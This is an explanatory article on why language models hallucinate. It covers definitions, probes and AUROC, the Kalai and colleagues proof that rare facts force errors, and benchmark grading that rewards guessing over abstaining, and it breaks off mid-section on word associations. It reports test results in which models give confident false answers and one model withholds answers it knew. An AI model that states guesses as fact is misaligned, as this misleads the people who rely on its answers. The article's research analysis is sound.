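# Sources of Hallucination in Language Models and the Limits of Factuality Checks

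## What hallucination means and what can be checked

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model makes without signalling doubt. It is typically an invented detail, such as a date, a legal citation or the title of a dissertation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025 they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each answer was a plausible birthday, and nothing in the wording marked it as a guess.

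A factuality check is any procedure that judges whether a model's statement is true or likely to be true. These checks examine quite different things, and the differences are hard to understand without knowing roughly how a model produces a sentence.

### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris". The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, running a hundred or more times to write a paragraph. Unless a developer adds a search tool or some other source, no step checks the text against facts about the world. The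 US standards agency NIST, in its 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI, attributes hallucination to this design, because the same statistical prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate text.

Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers attached to it, and the model revises that list in a series of stages, or layers. A hidden state is the list (a vector, in mathematical terms) as it stands after a given layer. Each layer adds two corrections to the vector that it receives, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

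new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward update transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the text into one score per token in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, or about 131,000 numbers per token in total. Users don't see these numbers, but anyone with access to the model's internals can record them.

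*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes two broad stages in which a model acquires its abilities. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers used in each layer's calculations, to reduce the prediction error. Post-training then changes the same weights so that the model follows instructions and gives the kind of answer that people prefer.

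Stored knowledge is information in a model's trained weights, as opposed to text in the prompt. Researchers can't yet look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, so they mostly test for stored knowledge by asking the model questions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, treat a fact as accessible if some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting gets the right answer without added hints or changes to the weights. A right answer shows that the fact is accessible (barring a lucky guess), but even after many wrong answers, another wording might still work. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of inaccessible facts as an upper bound.

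### Which errors count

Many wrong outputs are not hallucinations, and misspellings are the clearest example. A good model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but no pattern would let it work out a birthday that is not in that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this statistical contrast central to their account in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

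Errors in counting and arithmetic are harder to classify. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues classifies this as hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, defines hallucination more narrowly, as an unsupported claim about the real world, and counts any other incorrect output as an error. The narrower definition seems more useful for studying causes, because a miscount is a failed computation that better knowledge of the world would not fix.

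A software agent hallucinates if it reports that it clicked a "Submit" button on a page that has no such button. If it describes the page correctly but then chooses a poor course of action, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls that a planning error.

Fiction written on request is not hallucination either. A story about an invented king contains many false sentences, but the user asked for fiction and nobody reads those sentences as fact. The same king in an answer to a history question would be a hallucination, so identifying one requires looking at the request as well as the text.

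Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a companion article to the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Kim and colleagues exclude both abstentions and hedged guesses from the term because a hedge, unlike a confident falsehood, warns the reader to check. Usage is still loose, and only 35% of the papers in their 2026 audit define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. A hedge also changes the claim. "The birthday is 3 July" is false if Kalai was born in October, but "the birthday may be 3 July" is a claim about likelihood, which is hard to refute unless it comes with a number. If abstentions are excluded, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A hallucination rate therefore means little without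 the share of questions the model answered.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and faithfulness is its agreement with the document or prompt the model was working from. The two usually go together, but they can conflict when the document is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly says Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the Moon. A summary that names Gagarin is faithful to the article but false. Changing the name to Neil Armstrong would make the statement true, but the summary would then contradict the article. Which version the user wants depends on whether the task is to report the article or to learn about the Moon landing.

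Liu and colleagues describe a case on which researchers would disagree. The prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might score this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a specialist in general question answering might score it as correct. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state three things before counting hallucinations: which world or document determines what is true, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They admit that evaluators would still have to make judgement calls, but others could inspect them.

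The word "unsupported" in the definition covers statements that go beyond a source without contradicting it. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a source that says apples can be green, yellow or red. "Apples can only be blue" contradicts the source, which the literature calls an intrinsic hallucination. "All apples are delicious" is an extrinsic hallucination because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. An extrinsic hallucination may still be true. If the false Moon article never mentions who was first in space, a summary that adds that it was Gagarin goes beyond the article but is correct. A checker that compares an answer with a document therefore measures faithfulness, and it measures factuality only to the extent that the document is accurate and covers the point.

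### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. According to Brunello, machine translation researchers borrowed the word for fluent output detached from the source sentence. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, traces it further back, to computer vision. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing. NIST prefers "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, and records the complaint that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines. That complaint largely applies to "confabulation" too, since it is also an analogy from psychiatry, as *Confabulation* (2024) acknowledges while listing the term's advantages. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for confident errors that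 no rewording corrects.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, and so is bullshitting even when its output is true. They are right that the same process produces true and false sentences. But the model's internal states could still differ between the two, and experiments can settle whether they do. "Hallucination" remains the ordinary term, and Liu and colleagues are probably right that it is too late to replace it.

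### Three questions about one false sentence

Someone who suspects that a model's sentence is a hallucination can ask three questions about it, and each needs a different kind of method to answer.

- Is the sentence false? The way to find out is to compare it with the world, or in practice with documents, databases or expert judgement that stand in for the world.
- Did the model show signs of error? Here an investigator puts the question several times and looks for disagreement among the answers, or reads the model's hidden states for patterns that tend to accompany mistakes.
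- What produced the sentence? This takes a study of causes: an analysis of the training data and the scoring, or an experiment that changes something inside the model and observes whether the answer changes with it.

Reviews of the field already separate detection from cause. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) labels a study "cause" if it explains the conditions that produce hallucinations and "detection" if it identifies them after they occur. A study can have both labels.

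In the birthday example, a public record would prove "3 July" false without any need to examine the model. The model also gave three different dates in three attempts, which is a sign of error that an observer can notice without knowing the true date, since at most one of them can be right. Neither finding explains why the model gave a date. The date may have been too rare in the training text to learn, training may have favoured an answer over an admission of ignorance, or both. The three different dates are consistent with all of these explanations.

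Signs of error also do not always match actual falsehood. A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and that correct answer will show the same signs of error as the wrong ones. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in the same terms every time, and a test that checks whether its answers agree would then pass the false answer.

### Probes and AUROC

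Much of the evidence on signs of error comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a language model's hidden states, in this case whether an answer is wrong. Training the probe does not change the language model. A researcher collects answers already marked right or wrong, records one hidden state for each (say, at the answer's last token in a middle layer), fits the probe to most of these examples and tests it on the rest.

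The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a toy hidden state of (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and a constant of −0.6, gives a total of 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts this total into a score of about 0.73. A probe for a model of Gaperon's size would have 4,096 weights and one constant to learn.

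A probe can only be as good as its labels, and the labels depend on how hallucination is defined. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), for instance, restricts the term to conflicts with world knowledge. A detector trained on such labels has not been trained to recognize unfaithful summaries.

Researchers usually report the quality of a detector as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives four right answers the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer at 0.9 outscores all four right ones, the one at 0.7 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The wrong answer therefore scores higher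 in nine of the twelve possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. The same calculation works for any check that produces a score, including one that measures how much repeated answers disagree.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it leaves out the threshold and how common errors are, which both matter in practice. If an operator flags every answer that scores above 0.6, this probe catches two of the three errors and wrongly flags one of the four correct answers. At the same rates, if 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the probe catches 40 errors and flags 235 correct answers. Only about one flag in seven then points to a real error, although the AUROC is still 0.75.

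## Rare facts and the reward for guessing

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang give the most developed account of why a model invents an answer, in a 2025 preprint that they revised for Nature in May 2026. They argue that pretraining makes a model guess at facts too rare to learn, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward it for guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining mathematically and support the claim about tests with an argument about incentives and one modest experiment.

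The Nature version opens with a test from November 2025, in which Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, as PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and none declined to answer or asked for more context.

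### From generating text to judging it

The theorem connects writing a valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. Judging looks easier, since it only requires a yes or no. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which matches its training text well will make errors in writing at least about twice as often as in judging. So if nothing in the training data helps distinguish a person's real birthday from a false one, a model trained on that data will state false birthdays.

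To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. Assume that the training text contains no errors at all, so that bad data cannot explain any mistake the model makes. Now build an exam for the judging task. Half of its items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge, without further training: it labels a text valid if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The result is then

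err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of the exam that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid");
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors;
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that those same texts have in the training distribution.

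The proof considers two kinds of mistake by the judge: accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. An accepted error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model must generate it with probability above 1/|E|, or the judge would have rejected it. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The judge can also err by rejecting valid texts. Suppose 30% of the training text lies at or below the threshold. All of it is valid, so the judge is wrong to reject it, and these mistakes make up 15% of the exam. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its probability on texts at or below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. The model therefore generates errors about 30% of the time, less |V|/|E| and δ, which is again twice the judge's error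 rate.

The example of a single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date when used to classify them. It classifies all the wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the right one, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

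This argument applies to anything that assigns probabilities to texts, such as a neural network or a table of word counts, regardless of how it works inside. The version with prompts has the same form, but it uses the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the corresponding events happen. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. The theorem requires much less than this. δ compares two totals at one threshold, and a model that knows no language can get δ to zero by giving every text the same probability.

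Pretraining pushes δ down because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose the model puts 70% of its probability on texts above the threshold, but only 60% of the training text lies there. If we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to total 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which is δ. Because the slope is positive, a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues conclude that local optimisation should make δ small for any class of models flexible enough to imitate this rescaling.

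This argument concerns what successful training tends to produce. Someone with access to the model can test it by sampling the training text and the model's output, then measuring how much of each lies above the threshold. Earlier measurements found that pretrained models satisfy related forms of calibration. That may not hold after post-training, which rewards the model for answers people prefer rather than for matching the frequencies of the training text.

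### Facts that appear only once

The general bound is useful only if we know how hard the judging task is. Kalai and colleagues can calculate this for one kind of fact, which they call arbitrary. A fact is arbitrary if the right answer is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. Birthdays are close to arbitrary. Each training example pairs a question with a response, which is either the right answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

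Singletons matter because a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses them to estimate the chance of encountering an unseen fact. If we have ten training examples, four might give Einstein's birthday, three might give Marie Curie's, and three might come from obituaries of three different people. When we remove any one example, its fact still appears in the other nine unless the example came from an obituary. Since this is true of three of the ten examples, 3/10 is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday to come up will be one that the training data never gave.

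If a birthday never appears in the training data, the model can judge proposed dates no better than chance. Its probabilities were fixed without any information about the true date, so we can treat that date as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the model, as judge, accepts 100 of the 365 dates for this person. It then rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and accepts, on average, 100/365 of the false ones. The true date and the false ones each make up half of the exam, so the expected error is exactly one half, and it would be the same if the judge accepted 10 dates or 300. The judge's error rate is therefore at least half the share of unseen facts, apart from chance variation. The theorem doubles this bound, which gives the share of unseen facts, and that is roughly the singleton rate.

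With all the correction terms, and with at least 99% probability, the bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The term with N allows for an unlucky sample. In the supplement to the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues derive this term in the general form 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. For γ = 0.01 this comes to (34.2 + 6 ln N)/√N, and they round 34.2 up to 35.

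For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146. The error rate is therefore at least 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%, minus δ. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is 2.42 and the bound is −2.2, which any model satisfies. A model trained on 1,000 birthdays would still make mistakes, but the proof is too coarse to guarantee it. At this singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only when there are more than about 330,000 examples, and at one million it is still below 8%.

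Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated learner whose error rate in the birthday case is at most about 20.1%. It memorises every answer it has seen. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Since a calibrated model's error rate in this case can't be lower than 18%, a cleverer calibrated algorithm could do only slightly better.

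This result may not carry over exactly to real models. The 20% is illustrative, not measured from any training set. The proof also assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic, and that each fact has only one wording. They expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail. Error rates can be lower, though, when facts are not arbitrary. For example, a person's year of birth is easier to guess than the day because a graduation date or first job narrows it down, and a model can use such clues even if it has never seen the person's birth recorded.

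*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2026) uses actual training runs to study the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. A monofact is a fact that appears once. Kalai and colleagues describe the results as largely corroborating the link.

### Errors that rarity does not explain

Few academic references should be singletons, because authors want people to find their work, and a paper's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' bibliographies. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. The bound allows this, since it is only a lower limit, but does not explain it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the model stores the information, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

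They treat a poor model as a second source of error and illustrate it with an old example. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. For the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the right continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must treat them alike and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Letter counting is a similar problem in modern models, since they work with tokens rather than letters.

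The theorem also covers these errors, because a poor model is also bad at telling true statements from false ones. But its prediction is much weaker here, because one has to know in advance what the model cannot represent. For singletons, one can calculate a minimum error rate before training begins by counting facts in the training data.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers have concluded that hallucination can never be eliminated. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that any computable language model will get the values of some computable function wrong. They count any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, which contains the forerunner of the singleton bound, has a similar title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

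If a hallucination has to be a confident falsehood, hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks questions up in a table of facts and prints "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. The dispute over inevitability is therefore partly about a definition. The theorem shows that a language model would have to give up calibration to behave like that program.

Suppose the training text always gives a date when someone's birthday comes up, and the model always replies "I don't know". Its error rate is zero. When used to judge responses, it accepts only "I don't know" and rejects the true date, so err_iiv is 0.5. But it puts all of its probability on a response that never occurs in the training text, so δ is 1. The lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero and so consistent with the model's zero error rate. Kalai and colleagues accept that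 "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

The calibration at stake is only calibration to the training text, and people who ask a chatbot a question do not care whether it says "I don't know" as often as the web does. A model can depart from the training text and still be calibrated about its own answers, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers would want to keep this second kind of calibration, but it does not measure hallucination either, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always reports 0% confidence has the largest error possible.

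Giving up calibration to the training text is also not enough by itself. If the model puts all its probability on 3 July and the true date is in October, δ is again 1, but the model is always wrong. The departure from the training text that helps is abstaining on the questions the model cannot answer. The lookup program can identify those questions by checking its list of facts. A neural network has no such list, and the theorem does not address whether the network can distinguish the facts it has learned from those it has not.

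So hallucination is inevitable for a model that only predicts text, on facts that cannot be learned from that text. If the model can also abstain, some hallucination may still be hard to avoid in practice, but the theorem does not show that it is inevitable.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training can reduce hallucination considerably, and some developers use factuality scores as rewards at this stage. Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts, however, may undermine these efforts. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training because the most prominent tests penalise models for admitting ignorance.

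Most of these tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Students have the same incentive to guess on multiple-choice exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers.

Suppose a model can answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If it abstains on the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets eight more right on average and scores 68, but it also gives 32 false answers that don't affect the score. Deducting three points for each error would lower the guessing score to 68 − 96 = −28 and leave the abstaining score at 60. A much smaller penalty would be enough to discourage guessing, because at a 20% chance of success, guessing lowers the expected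 score once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point per error.

More generally, if an error loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit for abstention. With 0.75 points for each "I don't know" and nothing for an error, the abstainer in the example gets 60 + 30 = 90 and the guesser gets 68.

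Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. The company's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed as they were, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

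Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common the problem was. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its ten-point scale gives an unhelpful response 3 or 4, while a fair response that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score below a false answer. The nine that gave none include SWE-bench, which grades software patches, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Specialised hallucination tests also existed, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that these tests can offset the many popular benchmarks that reward guessing.

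The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is uncertain how strongly benchmark scores shape the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, and three of the four have worked at OpenAI, so they should know how developers make these choices. But they do not document a case in which a developer rejected a remedy because it lowered accuracy. Their own example is partial evidence against the claim, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

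### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model what the penalty is, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of building separate ones for hallucination. If the penalty is stated, the model doesn't have to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. The same model can then guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high, and evaluators can test whether it does.

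Their experiment tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a remedy for hallucination. In February 2026 they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the remedy, the model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It returns the first answer if they do and says "I don't know" if they don't. In the open-rubric runs, the prompt also stated how much credit an abstention would earn, at levels equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

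Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the remedy and then with it.

| Model | Plain question, penalty 0 (accuracy) | Plain question, penalty 1 | Penalty 0 stated | Penalty 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
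| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With plain questions, the remedy lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think it had made them worse. But it also removed a large share of their errors. GPT-5's error rate, calculated as accuracy minus the score at penalty 1, fell from 44% to 14%, and Claude's fell from 30% to 20%. When the penalty was stated, the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty.

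Simply stating the rule also raised some scores. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 without the remedy went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to make its best guess, so it had been withholding some answers it could get right. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the remedy scored below zero, so it would have done better to answer nothing. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence.

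I would not read too much into the column for a stated penalty of 0.

In the runs without a penalty, abstaining earned no points, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points came from having a second attempt, and the procedure that cut the errors would still have lowered accuracy. The runs with a penalty therefore provide the strongest evidence for open rubrics.

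No model in the experiment was trained on open-rubric scores either, so the results show which version of a system such a test would favour, but not that models developed under the test would hallucinate less. The experiment covers one set of short questions, and the models ran at default settings, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A model could learn to respect a stated penalty and still guess when the prompt mentions none.

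### How often models guess in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark with this argument in mind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

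incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get fully right, so it leaves out correct answers. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%, although it made more than four times as many errors.

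The original benchmark had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guess far less. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report from late October, put Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on the effort setting, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's results page, lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort.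 Differences this large between leading models suggest that developers can lower a high rate of guessing.

However, a low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third on the same list at 8%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right at maximum effort and has a net score of 67. If the net score is still the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as it was in the 2025 version, Fable gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Since it does not get 21% right, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%, close to Astra's.

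Whether that is too much guessing depends on how harmful an error is. When Fable gives an answer, it is right about 87% of the time. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would score 79 − 36 = 43, well above the zero it would get for never answering. With a penalty of 9, it would score 79 − 108 = −29. A user for whom errors are that harmful would be better off with no answers at all, unless the model became more cautious when told the stakes.

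Artificial Analysis has also changed the incentives in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. The model in the earlier example, which knows 60 answers out of 100, would earn 11 of these 15 points by abstaining on the rest and only 6.8 by guessing. Most of the index still consists of tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, but a developer who wants to rank higher now has some reason to train a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

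## Learned associations that override the right answer

A model can also get a fact wrong after learning it. During training, a model learns associations, which are statistical links between words or entities. Some reflect facts, and others only reflect which words tend to appear together. If a misleading association is stronger than the one that leads to the right answer, the model may answer incorrectly. The singleton bound does not explain these errors because it concerns facts that the model had little chance to learn.

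A missing-knowledge error is a hallucination that occurs because the model lacks a fact or cannot retrieve it. A misapplied-knowledge error is a hallucination that occurs even though the model gives the right fact when asked in a different way. More training text about the subject could fix a missing-knowledge error but might not help with a misapplied-knowledge error.

### Two biases in inference tests

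*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence. In these tasks, a model reads a premise and must decide whether a hypothesis follows from it, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" implies "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse does not hold.

McKenna and colleagues found that a model tends to accept a hypothesis that its training text probably contains, whatever the premise. They call this the attestation bias. They could not search the training text of most models, so they asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true".

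To isolate the bias, the researchers replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one and kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. After the swap, a model that says the premise implies the hypothesis is nearly always wrong, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises still implied the hypothesis by accident. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely, respectively, to make this mistake if they had called the hypothesis true.

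A further test changed the names and kept the verbs. For example, "India exports tons of rice, so India exports rice" became an inference about Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies. The new inference is just as valid, but the models' answers changed. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work as an index to memorised statements.

Their second bias, the relative-frequency bias, is a tendency to accept an inference when the premise uses rarer wording than the hypothesis. This often gives the right answer, because specific words are rarer than the general words they imply, as "sprint" implies "run". Using word counts from Google's book collection, they found the three models 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a bad inference when the premise was rarer.

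Either bias can look like understanding. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol" but not the reverse, and a model that only compared word frequencies would get both directions right. When the attestation bias favored the wrong answer, some models did little better than chance. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the biases do not depend on post-training. The ratios come from models that are now several generations old. A 2024 follow-up, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, makes use of the attestation bias by having a model generate factual variants of a question and treating its answers to them as extra evidence.

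### Finding the words that trigger an error

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from memorised statements to any combination of words in a prompt. In one example, a text describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description, but the model may complete the name as Elton John, who was born in England, because "successful singer" and "El" together are so strongly associated with him that they outweigh the birthplace. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes the error even more likely because Elton John wrote songs for that film, although the sentence doesn't help identify the singer.

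A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting any number of tokens and keeping the rest in order. The remaining tokens need not be neighbours, so "singer … New York … El" is a subsequence of the text about the singer. Sun and colleagues measure the association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a piece of output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o is in the output, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o is in the output)]

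Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's outputs overall, but in 20% when the prompt contains "singer" and "El". The ratio is 20, so Ψ is about 3.0. A value of zero would mean the subsequence makes no difference.

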